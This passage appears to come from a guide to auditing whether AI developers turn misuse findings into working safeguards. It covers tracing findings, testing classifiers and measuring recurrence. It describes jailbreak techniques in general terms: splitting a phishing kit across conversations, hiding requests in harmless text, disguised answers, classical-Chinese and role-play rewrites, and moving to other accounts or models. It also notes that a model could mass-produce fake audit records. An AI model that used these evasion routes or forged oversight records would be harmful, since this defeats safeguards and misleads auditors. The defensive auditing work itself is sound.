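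Suppose a user builds a phishing kit, a set of fake login pages for stealing passwords, in small pieces across five conversations. The developer's classifier checks each conversation separately and flags none of them. The classifier ran as designed but could not have caught the user, so the control was ineffective. If the classifier had flagged the fifth conversation and an employee had closed the alert without opening it, the fault would have been in how staff operated the control.

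A finding can call for a change even if nobody came to harm. PCAOB auditors judge how serious a weakness is by whether the control could reasonably be expected to fail and how much damage a failure could do, whether or not the weakness has caused an error yet. An AI auditor can apply the same test to a phishing kit that the user never deployed.

Some weaknesses show only in a group of findings. Fifteen blocked requests with the same new wording could mean that attackers are close to finding a way past the block, even if any one of those requests may need no response. So the readers should also see a summary of similar findings up to that date. QSIT inspectors likewise checked whether manufacturers compared problems across different sources of data.

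As in a team evaluation of an SMS, the readers record their answers before discussing them, and the auditor reports how much the result depends on any disagreements. The auditor then uncovers the developer's diagnoses. If the developer recorded most classifier failures as misbehaviour by individual users, that may explain why few controls changed.

### Following a finding to the live system

In a *walkthrough*, a financial auditor follows one transaction from its origin until it appears in the company's accounts, using the same documents and software as the staff. At each important point, the auditor asks employees what they think the procedure requires. An auditor of an AI developer can follow a misuse finding in the same way, looking for a decision about the control, an approved change to it and a deployed version of the changed control.

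For the phishing kit, the decision might appear in the minutes of a risk review where managers agreed that the classifier should read a user's recent conversations together. The approved change would be an engineering request that describes the new behaviour and names the person who authorised it. A developer could announce the change at this stage, but the change won't protect anyone until it is running.

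To check this last link, device inspectors using QSIT confirmed that the shop-floor instructions for sterilising products were the latest approved revision. An AI auditor can watch an engineer look up which version of the classifier is running on the live servers and compare it with the approved one. The new version may be running for only a tenth of users, or someone may have withdrawn it after complaints about false alarms.

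The auditor should also check how widely the developer applied the change. Under the FDA's 2026 programme, inspectors check whether a manufacturer's corrections dealt with products already in the field. For an AI developer, those would include older models still on sale. QSIT inspectors asked manufacturers why they had not extended a correction further. If the developer now links conversations on its consumer app but not in its API, the person with the phishing kit can switch to the API.

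An FDA task list for MDSAP treats design changes that result from corrective action separately from process changes. An AI developer makes both kinds. A redesigned classifier leaves a version history, whereas a new rule for alert reviewers may exist only as a page of instructions. To confirm that the reviewers adopted the rule, the auditor has to talk to them and read some of their recent cases.

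AS 2201 lists four ways of testing a control, ordered from the weakest evidence they usually provide to the strongest: asking people about it, watching it, inspecting documents, and carrying it out again independently. Asking people is never enough by itself to conclude that a control is effective. The same caution should apply when a safety manager tells an auditor that a problem has been fixed.

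### Working back from recent changes

The auditor also works backward from a list of every control that changed during the period, asking what prompted each change. The list should come from the system that engineers use to deploy software, because a list written for the auditor may contain only the good examples. In QSIT's simpler version of this check, inspectors reviewed one design change from before production and one from after it. The guide listed customer complaints as one possible cause of a change.

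Tracing backwards from changed controls to findings can expose gaps that forward tracing misses. Suppose the deployment records show 25 changed controls, and engineers attribute ten of them to misuse findings. If two of those ten findings are not in the log, the log is incomplete, even if the earlier check found nothing missing. If a third was logged only after engineers had finished the change, someone may have added it to make the change look like a response.

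Some of the other fifteen changes will have accompanied new models, and others may have followed a newspaper story or a request from a large customer. A developer that changes its controls mainly after bad publicity is learning little from its own monitoring. The auditor cannot use this list of changes to calculate how often the loop fails, because the list leaves out findings that led to no change.

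### Telling whether the finding caused the change

A finding may not have caused the change that follows it. Developers update classifiers often, so some relevant change will follow almost any finding within a few weeks. The auditor has to judge whether the developer would have made the same change at the same time without the finding.

| Evidence | Points to the finding as the cause | Points to an earlier plan |
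|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Engineers started work soon after the finding | Code, budget or approval predates the finding |
| Design records | Engineers cited the case or tested the new control on its prompts | Engineers gave another reason and used other test data |
| Earlier roadmaps | Managers had not planned the change | Managers had planned the same change for the same date |
| Interviews | Engineers describe the case without prompting | Engineers name a product launch or a customer's request |

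An auditor can use timestamps to rule out a finding as the cause of a changed control, but not to prove that it was the cause. If engineers wrote the new classifier in February, a finding from March did not prompt it. If they wrote it in April, the auditor still needs a design record or a credible witness. Design records are usually the best evidence, because engineers write them to do their work and seldom with an auditor in mind. For example, if the tests for the new classifier include prompts from the phishing case, somebody took them from the finding.

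The most useful roadmaps are versions that managers saved before the finding. Roadmaps can also show that a finding was only part of the reason for a change. Suppose managers had planned in January to let the classifier read several conversations together by the end of the year. After the phishing case in March, they moved the work up to May and added fake login pages to its targets. The finding changed the date and scope of a project that was already planned. The auditor should count this as a traced change if the records show the specific difference, but label it separately from changes that the finding started.

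Interviews work best before the engineers see the file. The auditor can interview two engineers separately and ask each an open question about why they built the new version. People tend to remember events as tidier than they were, so interviews should support the written evidence, not replace it.

One change can address several findings. If four findings all led to the same update, the loop worked once, so the auditor should report the number of separate changes as well as the number of findings.

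### When a decision to change nothing is sound

A risk review can rightly end without a change. Suppose a classifier misses some questions about picking locks. Tightening it would block questions from locksmiths and people locked out of their homes, and library books contain the same instructions. A manager who weighs these facts and leaves the classifier unchanged has used the loop properly.

Device regulation requires someone to decide whether a problem needs action. MDSAP's *Nonconformity and Corrective Action Procedure* (2024) places this step between finding the problem's cause and deciding what to do. QSIT inspectors sampled cases where a manufacturer had decided that no action was needed, and verified that it was not still distributing faulty products.

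An auditor can accept a refusal if the file meets four conditions:

- A named person with the authority to accept the risk made the decision.
- That person recorded it before the case closed.
- The reasons address the weakness that the finding exposed, and at least one possible remedy.
- The record names a date or an event that would reopen the question.

"Trend under monitoring" fails the third condition, and usually the fourth. The auditor should also check what happened after the decision. If questions about lock-picking were followed by several burglaries planned with the model, the manager should have reopened the decision.

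Approved changes also need owners and dates. A change without an owner often doesn't get made, and one that took eleven months after a finding about explosives left users exposed in the meantime. The auditor should record the time from finding to decision and from decision to deployment, because different people usually cause the two delays.

### A worked example with 400 findings

A hypothetical developer logs 400 misuse findings in a year. The auditor starts work some months after the year ends, checks the log and samples 60 findings at random. The readers judge that the controls worked in 33 cases and that staff failed to follow a control in seven. The auditor traces forward the other 20, which showed an ineffective control or a new hazard.

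| Stage | Findings remaining | Findings that dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Called for a return to risk management | 20 | |
| Reached risk review | 9 | 11 |
| Followed by a deployed change | 6 | 3 |
| Change traceable to the finding | 4 | 2 |

Four of the 20 findings led to a traceable change, which is a rate of 20 per cent. Because the sample is small, the auditor should also give an exact 95 per cent interval, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower end is the true rate at which a sample of 20 would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of containing four or more successes. Its upper end is the rate at which there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of four or fewer. The interval runs from 5.7 to 43.7 per cent. (It is slightly too wide, because the auditor sampled a fair part of a limited log. It may be too narrow if several findings depended on the same change.)

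That interval is wide, but its upper end is below half, so the auditor can firmly conclude that most findings that called for a new or redesigned control did not produce a change the auditor could trace. Under AS 2201, an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it works. Even if all 20 findings had led to traceable changes, the formula for the completeness check would have allowed a failure rate of up to 14 per cent.

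Where findings dropped out matters more to the developer than the rate. Eleven of the 16 never reached risk review. If the files show that investigators closed eight of those by banning the user and three by reminding staff to be careful, the developer's main problem is diagnosis, and hiring more engineers to build classifiers would not solve it.

Three more findings reached risk review but led to no deployed change. In one case, managers gave sound reasons for leaving the control alone. In another, they approved a change, but the team responsible broke up before building it. The third file contains no decision. In the last two of the 16 cases, a relevant change followed. One change had been on the roadmap for months with the same date and scope, and engineers attributed the other to a new product.

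Since one refusal was sound, the loop worked properly for five of the 20 findings, or 25 per cent, with an interval from 8.7 to 49.1 per cent. The auditor should publish both figures, because the first alone might lead readers to think that every unchanged control was a failure, and the second depends on the auditor's opinion of the managers' reasons.

Dividing by all 60 findings instead would give 4 ÷ 60 = 6.7 per cent, which is hard to interpret. A second developer with four traceable changes from 60 findings would also have a rate of 6.7 per cent, even if only five of its findings called for a change. It would have dealt with 80 per cent of the weaknesses it found, compared with 20 per cent for the first developer. This rate would also fall whenever a developer logged more harmless attempts, which would discourage thorough logging.

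The narrower denominator also has a weakness, because it depends on the readers' judgement. If one reader thought that 24 findings called for a change, and the same four led to one, the rate would be 17 per cent. The auditor can show both results, which lead to the same conclusion here but might not in a closer case.

If the sample is typical, about 133 of the 400 findings called for a new or redesigned control, and about 27 led to a traceable one. On the aviation scale, the four complete trails support a grade of "operating". An assessor using EASA's 2023 tool might disagree, because more than half of the relevant findings never got back to risk management.

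### How financial auditors and device inspectors differ

Financial auditors give an opinion on a company's controls as of a particular date. If a company replaces a weak control early enough for the auditor to test the new one, AS 2201 does not require the auditor to test the old one for that opinion. An auditor of an assurance loop can't ignore the old control, because the new one may not address the weakness that the finding exposed.

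Financial auditors also look for *material weaknesses*, which are serious enough that a major error in the accounts could get through. They don't have to search for smaller ones, but the AI auditor samples ordinary findings because they show how the process usually works. A developer may handle a bioweapons case well while its everyday fraud findings lead to no change in its controls.

Detailed standards don't guarantee good audits. PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) reported that inspectors had frequently found significant deficiencies in audits of internal control over the previous three years, including in auditors' testing of management reviews. A developer's risk review is a control of this kind, and an auditor can learn little from signed minutes about how carefully anyone read the case. The auditor should find out what the reviewers asked and whether they ever rejected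 a proposal.

Corrective action for medical devices is the closer match. Guidance from the Global Harmonization Task Force (2010), a group of device regulators and manufacturers, sets out a sequence of investigating a problem, identifying its root cause, choosing actions, verifying them, implementing them and determining whether they were effective. An AI auditor could use this sequence as a template for a complete file. Anyone borrowing from MDSAP should use the latest edition, because the programme revised its audit approach in February 2026, according to NSF's *MDSAP Audit Approach Update* (2026).

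Under US law, a medical device counts as adulterated if its manufacturer delays, denies or limits an FDA inspection. No private auditor has that sanction. An AI developer needs to record which version of a classifier was running on which day, because it may replace the classifier several times between a finding and an audit.

### Confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to protect misuse files, which may contain private conversations, instructions for weapons, details that would help attackers, or evidence in a police investigation. Most of the procedure doesn't require taking the files off the developer's premises. The auditor can read them there, with code numbers in place of users' names, and publish only the counts. For findings on biological weapons, a specialist with suitable clearance can read the files and answer the auditor's questions about the control.

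Developers may also fear that employees will be less frank if an auditor can read internal criticism. Under QSIT's compromise, inspectors did not ask for the results of internal audits or management reviews, but they could see the raw data behind them. An AI auditor could ask for case files, decisions and deployment records, but not internal audit reports. The auditor would find it harder to do without the minutes of risk reviews, since they may contain the only record of the reasons for a refusal, but the developer could provide the relevant extracts.

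The developer should not be able to replace a sensitive case with an easier one. If it withholds a file, the auditor should keep the case in the sample and report a range. In the worked example, if the developer had refused to show the change records for three of the 16 findings that dropped out, the auditor would report that between four and seven of the 20 findings, or 20 to 35 per cent, led to a traceable change. If too much is missing for the range to be useful, the auditor should give no conclusion. PCAOB auditors must likewise disclaim an opinion or withdraw when a company restricts the scope of their work.

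### Staged records

A developer that knows what auditors look for could write the missing decision records afterwards, and a language model could produce hundreds of plausible ones overnight. Reading more of these files would not help the auditor, because more evidence of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence" (PCAOB, *AS 1105*).

The auditor needs records that are difficult to alter without leaving a trace. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 15*, the predecessor of AS 1105, explains that the reliability of a company's internal documents depends on its controls over producing them. At a developer, the auditor should find out who can edit a closed case and whether the software keeps every earlier version. If someone first saved a decision in October but dated it March, the edit history would show the discrepancy, while a printout would not.

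Financial auditors face a similar problem when outside documents, such as purchase orders, reach them through the company. PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) describes how the auditor can either test whether the company modified the information or test the company's controls over receiving, maintaining and processing it. An auditor of an AI developer can run the first test by asking a researcher for their original email about a jailbreak and comparing it with the developer's copy.

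Surprise also makes deception harder. Under AS 2201, auditors should vary the nature, timing and extent of their tests from year to year. An AI auditor could name the sampled cases on the morning of the visit and export the files that day. To deceive an auditor who also checks outside emails, software histories and separate interviews, a developer would have to falsify records consistently across several systems and persuade several employees to lie. A determined developer might manage that for one case but would struggle to do it for 20 cases chosen by the auditor.

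### Closure targets

If customers or regulators compare developers by their rate of traceable changes, managers will set targets for it. Employees could then meet the targets by making trivial changes, linking old findings to changes already under way, or logging fewer difficult cases. Targets for closing cases quickly cause a similar problem because they favor banning a user, which takes minutes, over redesigning a classifier, which takes weeks.

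The procedure limits these tactics in several ways. The developer cannot shrink the denominator by relabelling findings, because the auditor's readers decide which ones called for a change. The auditor finds missing cases by checking outside sources, and finds links that someone added later by checking design records. To guard against trivial changes, before the readers see what the developer did, the auditor can ask them to write down what a useful change would have to achieve. For example, an extra line in the usage policy would not meet their description for the phishing kit.

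The auditor should also find out whether employees' bonuses or performance reviews depend on closing cases, and look more closely at cases closed just before a deadline. QSIT inspectors checked whether similar problems occurred after a correction, and an auditor of AI misuse findings can search the log for findings that repeat a closed one.

Publishing the rate without a pass mark, as SM ICG recommends for scores in aviation, would reduce the pressure. The developer in the example would learn more from the eleven findings that never reached risk review than from a target of, say, 50 per cent. It could reach that target next year by approving ten small changes.

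## How to test whether the changed control works

Once an auditor has traced a misuse finding to a changed control on the live system, the evidence supports a grade of "operating". A grade of "effective" also requires evidence that the change reduced misuse. The auditor can look for this by repeating the original misuse, trying variants that nobody used to build the control, measuring how often the misuse recurs, and comparing users or periods with and without the change.

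In the earlier example, a user built a phishing kit across five conversations. The developer has since introduced a classifier that reads a user's recent conversations together.

### Repeating the original misuse

The auditor needs the prompts from the case file, the old and new classifiers, and the same AI model to run with each. Testers send the five conversations through each classifier and record how often it stops the user from getting a working kit. They repeat the sequence perhaps a hundred times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently.

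Ideally, the old classifier almost never stops the kit and the new one nearly always does. If the old one also stops the kit, the testers have not reproduced the weakness, perhaps because they are using a newer model that refuses the requests anyway. Developers should therefore keep retired classifiers and models available for testing.

Testers also need to know which safeguard stopped the user. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes tests of a monitor that links activity across separate sessions, as the phishing case requires. Beside each answer, the testers could see whether the monitor would block the request and which group of related activity it had put the request in. This let them tell the monitor's interventions from the model's own behaviour.

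A block counts only if it comes before the attacker achieves the goal. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives a monitor credit only if its first alarm falls between the AI agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and passes the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 would correctly identify the misuse but come too late to stop it.

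Anthropic has published a result of this kind. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Anthropic's Fable 5 model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers found both extraordinarily strong, but gives no figures from the tests.

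Even a control that blocks 99 per cent of attempts can let a persistent attacker through. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The developer would need another control, such as a limit on repeated attempts, to stop that person.

The main danger in repeating the original case is that the developer may have fixed only that case. *P2Patch* (2026) reports a similar problem in software repair. An AI system repaired security flaws, guided in each case by an input that triggered the flaw. Every repair blocked the original input, but in 41 of 101 runs an attacking agent then found another way to exploit the same flaw.

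### Trying unseen variants

To find such narrow fixes, testers write new versions of the misuse that the developer did not use to train or tune the control. For the phishing case, they might change the language, the type of login page, the number of conversations and the order of the work. They then measure the share of versions that the control stops, preferably broken down by type because an overall average can hide a weak spot.

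This test is misleading if the variants are too similar to the training data, which can happen if the same language model wrote both. It is also misleading if the variants are too garbled for the AI model to produce anything useful, so testers should check that each one yields a working result when the control is off.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers showed each defence a few successful examples of each of six jailbreak strategies, and in some tests only one. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each strategy, which the researchers used to update five types of defence on three AI models. They then tested the defences against new attacks that used the same strategies and against variants the defences had not seen.

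The best defence was a retrained classifier that screened users' requests. Given one example of each strategy, it cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the familiar strategies and more than 15 on the variants. A developer that tested only the familiar strategies would have greatly overestimated its protection. The imitations also reduced the average success rate across both sets of attacks, from about 12 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

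The classifier refused slightly more harmless requests after the update. Peng and colleagues measured this on a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that also supplied some of the training data. They suggest that the classifier's familiarity with the collection partly explains the small increase.

The variants in the study came from a fixed list, so no attacker studied the updated defence to find a way round it. The study also assumed that a developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues warn that a quick response may not be enough when a single harmful answer can cause substantial damage.

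### Later experiments on updated safeguards

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tests a guardrail (a separate model that screens requests) that retrains itself on attacks that look unusual. The paper compares updated guardrails with identical ones left unchanged. The unchanged ones did not improve as each wave of attacks continued, while AdaptiveGuard learned to block new attacks without losing its ability to judge familiar requests. This comparison makes it much easier to attribute the improvement to the update.

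A later trial exposed a limit of this approach. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on six new threats. Two were types of misinformation written in ordinary language. The detector did not flag these two as unusual, so AdaptiveGuard never adapted to them.

Ming and colleagues were mainly testing their own system, which updates a guardrail sold by the Chinese company Sangfor. After staff confirm that a threat has got past the guardrail, AI agents write training examples, retrain the guardrail and test it. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a less widely used language, and staff took over. An update took 16 to 24 hours, while the manual process took 40 to 90.

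The researchers scored each version on F1, which has a maximum of 100 and falls when a classifier misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones. They used test cases from real traffic that they had kept out of training. For the three jailbreak techniques, they also used attacks that other researchers had published. The table compares the original guardrail with the sixth update.

| Technique | Score on Sangfor's traffic | Score on published attacks |
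|---|---|---|
| Rewriting requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 to 96.2 | 74.8 to 94.0 |
| Role-play | 84.1 to 97.9 | 82.2 to 97.1 |
| Disguising requests as mathematical symbols | 58.0 to 97.0 | 71.5 to 92.4 |

The gains on published attacks are good evidence that the guardrail learned more than the wording of Sangfor's own cases. The guardrail's scores on six general safety tests also stayed about the same or rose.

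Error rates for the role-play threat show why testers must include harmless requests. The original guardrail already caught 97.4 per cent of the harmful requests, so a retest using only those requests would have suggested that it worked well. But it also flagged 66.9 per cent of the harmless ones. After the update, it caught 97.7 per cent of the harmful requests and flagged only 1.7 per cent of the harmless ones.

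Sangfor's rule for releasing an update is a useful model for AI developers. A new version must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new training data, and versions that fall in between get further training. The 14 threats count as dealt with because the guardrail passed Sangfor's tests, but the paper does not report whether misuse by customers' users fell. The system also handles only single requests or exchanges, so it would not have caught the phishing kit.

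### Bug bounties and outside testers

A fixed set of variants can't show what a determined person would try next, so a developer can also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to break its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which guard against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

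Their testing of the oldest version exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that a classifier checking only the answer would not flag it. Anthropic's researchers responded with a classifier that checks the answer together with the request, and later versions needed less computation to do this.

Participants had to get answers to eight dangerous questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

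| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal signals | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

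The rate fell by almost three-quarters, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If the final version were no better, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The versions also protected different AI models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments partway through.

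A bounty can also miss attacks that better-equipped people would find. On the third version, no participant found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Independent testers can compare different companies' models as well as versions of the same model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen by experts, in five areas of weapons and cyber misuse. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one area.

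In July 2026 the random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts' combinations produced 385 and 231, respectively. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a strong result, but it doesn't rule out jailbreaks for those two models. There were more than 100 million possible combinations, and by the formula for the completeness check, finding none in 1,000 random trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3 per cent, or about 300,000 working combinations. The testers also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses.

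A comparison of two Grok versions shows how a fix can be too narrow. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas the newer model had about as many as before, or more. An auditor would see a success after following a biology finding but not after following a cyber finding.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a step-by-step plan for testing safeguards. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

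### Measuring recurrence in real use

A control can pass every laboratory test and still fail to reduce misuse, so the auditor also needs evidence from real users. The developer could track the number of similar cases it detects per million conversations as a safety performance indicator, but that number depends on the quality of its monitoring as well as the amount of misuse.

Suppose the developer detects 40 phishing cases per million conversations before the change and 30 afterwards.

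| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Detected cases per million | 40 | 30 |
| Share of real cases detected | 80% | 50% |
| Real cases per million | 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 | 30 ÷ 0.5 = 60 |

Detections fell by 25 per cent while misuse rose by 20 per cent. This could happen if users learned that the classifier links conversations and spread their work across several accounts, where monitoring is weaker. A successful change could also look like a failure. If real cases fell from 60 to 45 while the detection rate rose from 50 to 80 per cent, detections would rise from 30 to 36.

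The auditor therefore has to estimate the detection rate before and after the change. One way is to plant test cases. People outside the monitoring team act out realistic misuse through ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the monitoring staff, and count how many cases the developer detects. They keep a sealed list of the planted cases so they can remove them from the misuse figures later.

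Automated tools can produce many such cases. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes one that creates complete records of an AI agent doing harmful or harmless work. The tool can vary the AI model, the user's persona and the length of the exchange while keeping the goal the same, which would help an auditor learn what kinds of misuse the monitor misses.

If the developer catches 80 of 100 planted cases before the change and 50 of 100 afterwards, the exact 95 per cent interval for the detection rate is 71 to 87 per cent before and 40 to 60 per cent after. The estimated number of real cases is then 46 to 56 per million before the change and 50 to 75 per million after. When both uncertainties are combined, real misuse could have fallen by about 4 per cent or risen by up to 49 per cent.

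Chance variation in the real detections adds further uncertainty. If the figures of 40 and 30 come from one million conversations in each period, the range widens to between a 29 per cent fall and a doubling. Planting 1,000 cases in each period and observing far more conversations would narrow the range. With 1,000 planted cases in each period and no chance variation in the real detections, the estimate would be a rise of 12 to 29 per cent.

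More planted cases will not help if they are easier to detect than real misuse. Pramod and colleagues warn that test results probably overstate safety, because real attackers can be more inventive. They tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 records of AI agents at work. Some of the misuse came from users who split up a harmful task, and some from harmful instructions hidden in material the agent read.

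Monitors that evaluated the agent's actions scored 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on hidden instructions. The score is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Monitors that evaluated the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on hidden instructions. An auditor should therefore not apply a detection rate measured on one kind of misuse to another.

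Independent review avoids the problem of artificial cases, because reviewers look for misuse in real conversations that the monitor did not flag. But misuse is rare. If there are 60 real cases per million conversations and the monitor misses half of them, reviewers who read 10,000 random conversations would find an average of 0.3 missed cases. Reviewers can work more efficiently by reading many of the conversations that the monitor scored just below its alarm threshold and a smaller random sample of the rest, then weighting the results to account for the different sampling rates.

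A second source of cases can also help estimate how many the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor detects 300 cases in ten million conversations, while banks and security companies independently report 60, of which the monitor had caught 30. Its estimated detection rate is 50 per cent, which implies 600 real cases, with a 95 per cent interval of about 475 to 815. If the outside organisations tend to notice the same obvious cases as the monitor, the estimated detection rate will be too high and the estimated number of real cases too low.

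Counting recurrences works best for common misuse such as phishing. A developer might see no attempt to make a nerve agent for years, with or without a good control, just as an airline with a weak SMS can go years without an accident. For rare and severe misuse, an auditor should rely on the laboratory tests and outside testers, and acknowledge that nobody has measured the control's effect on real harm.

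### Comparing users or periods

Misuse may fall after a change for some other reason. For example, police might have arrested a phishing gang that month. Developers are also likely to change a control after an unusual burst of misuse, which would often have subsided anyway. The auditor should look at misuse over several months before the change and, if possible, at a similar kind of misuse that the change did not affect.

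A fairer test compares users who have the new control with users who don't yet have it. Many developers introduce software gradually. If they choose the early accounts at random, the two groups should be alike, and the auditor can compare confirmed misuse in each. The developer should not delay a safeguard against severe harm just to create a comparison group.

Attackers can distort even a randomised comparison by opening new accounts. Suppose 100 people want to build phishing kits, and half are in the group with the new control. The control stops 20 of those 50, and each of the 20 opens one new account. Ten land in the group without the control and succeed, while the other ten are stopped again. The auditor counts 30 successes with the control and 60 without it, and concludes that the control halves misuse, although it stopped only 20 of the 50 people originally assigned to it, or 40 per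 cent. Assigning linked accounts to the same group would reduce this error.

Developers can also run a new classifier on real traffic without letting it block anything, and record what it would have blocked. Cunningham and colleagues did this with their final version for a month from 1 December 2025 and measured a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent. Running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations keeps differences between users from affecting the comparison. But the new classifier blocks no one during the trial, so the trial can't show how attackers will respond to being blocked by it.

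### Harm to legitimate users

A classifier that refused everything would stop all phishing kits, so the auditor also has to measure how the change affects legitimate users. For this example, testers should include requests from companies that train staff to recognise fake emails, and a sample of ordinary conversations. They should record how often each classifier refuses them, and agree on an acceptable limit before seeing the results.

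Because misuse is rare, even a low false alarm rate can affect many innocent people. Pramod and colleagues compare monitors at a false alarm rate below 10 per cent. In a million conversations with 50 real cases, a 10 per cent rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms. That might be tolerable for a first check that passes suspicious conversations to a better classifier, but not for one that blocks users.

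An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose a classifier refuses 0.05 per cent of all requests, and every refused request comes from security trainers, who make 0.1 per cent of requests. The classifier would be refusing half of the trainers' requests, although the overall rate looks excellent.

Anthropic's safeguards show both sides of this trade-off. The new Fable 5 classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one. The company told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms as it refined classifiers for new threats. It was much stricter with biology, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model instead.

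In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in testing. Anthropic verified that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but did not publish how often it did so. An auditor would need that figure too, because loosening a control can reopen the original weakness.

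### Misuse that moves elsewhere

Users may switch to another model when one blocks them, as the researchers at Zhipu did. Suppose that, per million conversations across all of a developer's products, phishing cases fall from 50 to 20 on its newest model but rise from 10 to 35 on an older one. The total falls only from 60 to 55 because the rise on the older model offsets most of the drop on the newest. The auditor should therefore count confirmed cases across all the developer's models and link accounts that share payment details or equipment.

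The Fable 5 case involves a different form of this problem. When the new classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. Unless Opus 4.8 has its own block, a user might get the same help after being refused. The consequences are probably minor here because Anthropic considers the work routine and defensive. Still, an auditor should always test the fallback model too.

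Misuse can also move to other companies' models. Timm and colleagues warn that malicious users could "shop around" after one model refuses them. No single developer can measure this well, though developers can share warnings, and outside testers can send the same requests to several companies' models. A control that displaces misuse can still help, because a criminal who has to use a weaker model may produce a worse phishing kit or give up. The auditor should report how much the control reduced misuse of the developer's own products, without claiming that misuse fell by the same amount overall.

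### When to retest

The two- or three-year cycle that European authorities use for airlines would be far too slow for an AI developer. The US government learned of Amazon's method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards within three days of the model's release, and the operator of the virology platform returned within days of Anthropic's ban.

No standard sets these intervals, but a reasonable schedule would begin before release. The developer should repeat the original case, the variants and the harmless requests on every new model or safeguard, including updates meant to reduce false refusals. Sangfor's system does much of this automatically within a day. Testers should repeat the main tests on the live system within 24 hours of release, because its settings may differ from those in the laboratory. Outside testers should start in the first week.

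After about 30 days, and again after 90, the auditor should re-estimate the detection rate and check for recurrence and displacement. A small developer may need longer to collect enough cases. The auditor should also retest immediately when someone publishes a new way around safeguards, even if the developer has changed nothing. AISI lists such discoveries among the outside developments that may affect what a model can do for its users.

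If a retest is overdue, the auditor should lower the grade from "effective" to "operating" until the retest is complete. The table applies the four grades to the phishing finding. Each grade also depends on the evidence for the grades above it in the table.

| Grade | Evidence that would earn it | Evidence that would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The developer has a written process for deciding whether a misuse finding needs a changed control, and for testing the change | The developer drops the process, or staff cannot produce a current version |
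| Suitable | The process covers misuse spread across conversations, applies to every model and product where the kit could be built, and has enough staff and test data | The developer launches a product whose conversations it cannot monitor, or the number of findings outgrows the team |
| Operating | Records link the phishing finding to a decision and to the new classifier, which is running on the live system; staff have tested it | The developer withdraws the classifier, leaves it off some products without a recorded reason, or stops testing it |
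| Effective | The classifier stops the original case and most unseen variants; real misuse has fallen after correction for the detection rate, by more than chance or displacement would explain; false refusals stay within the agreed limit | Testers find a reliable way round it; corrected misuse returns to its old level or moves to another of the developer's models; false refusals exceed the limit; or a retest is overdue |
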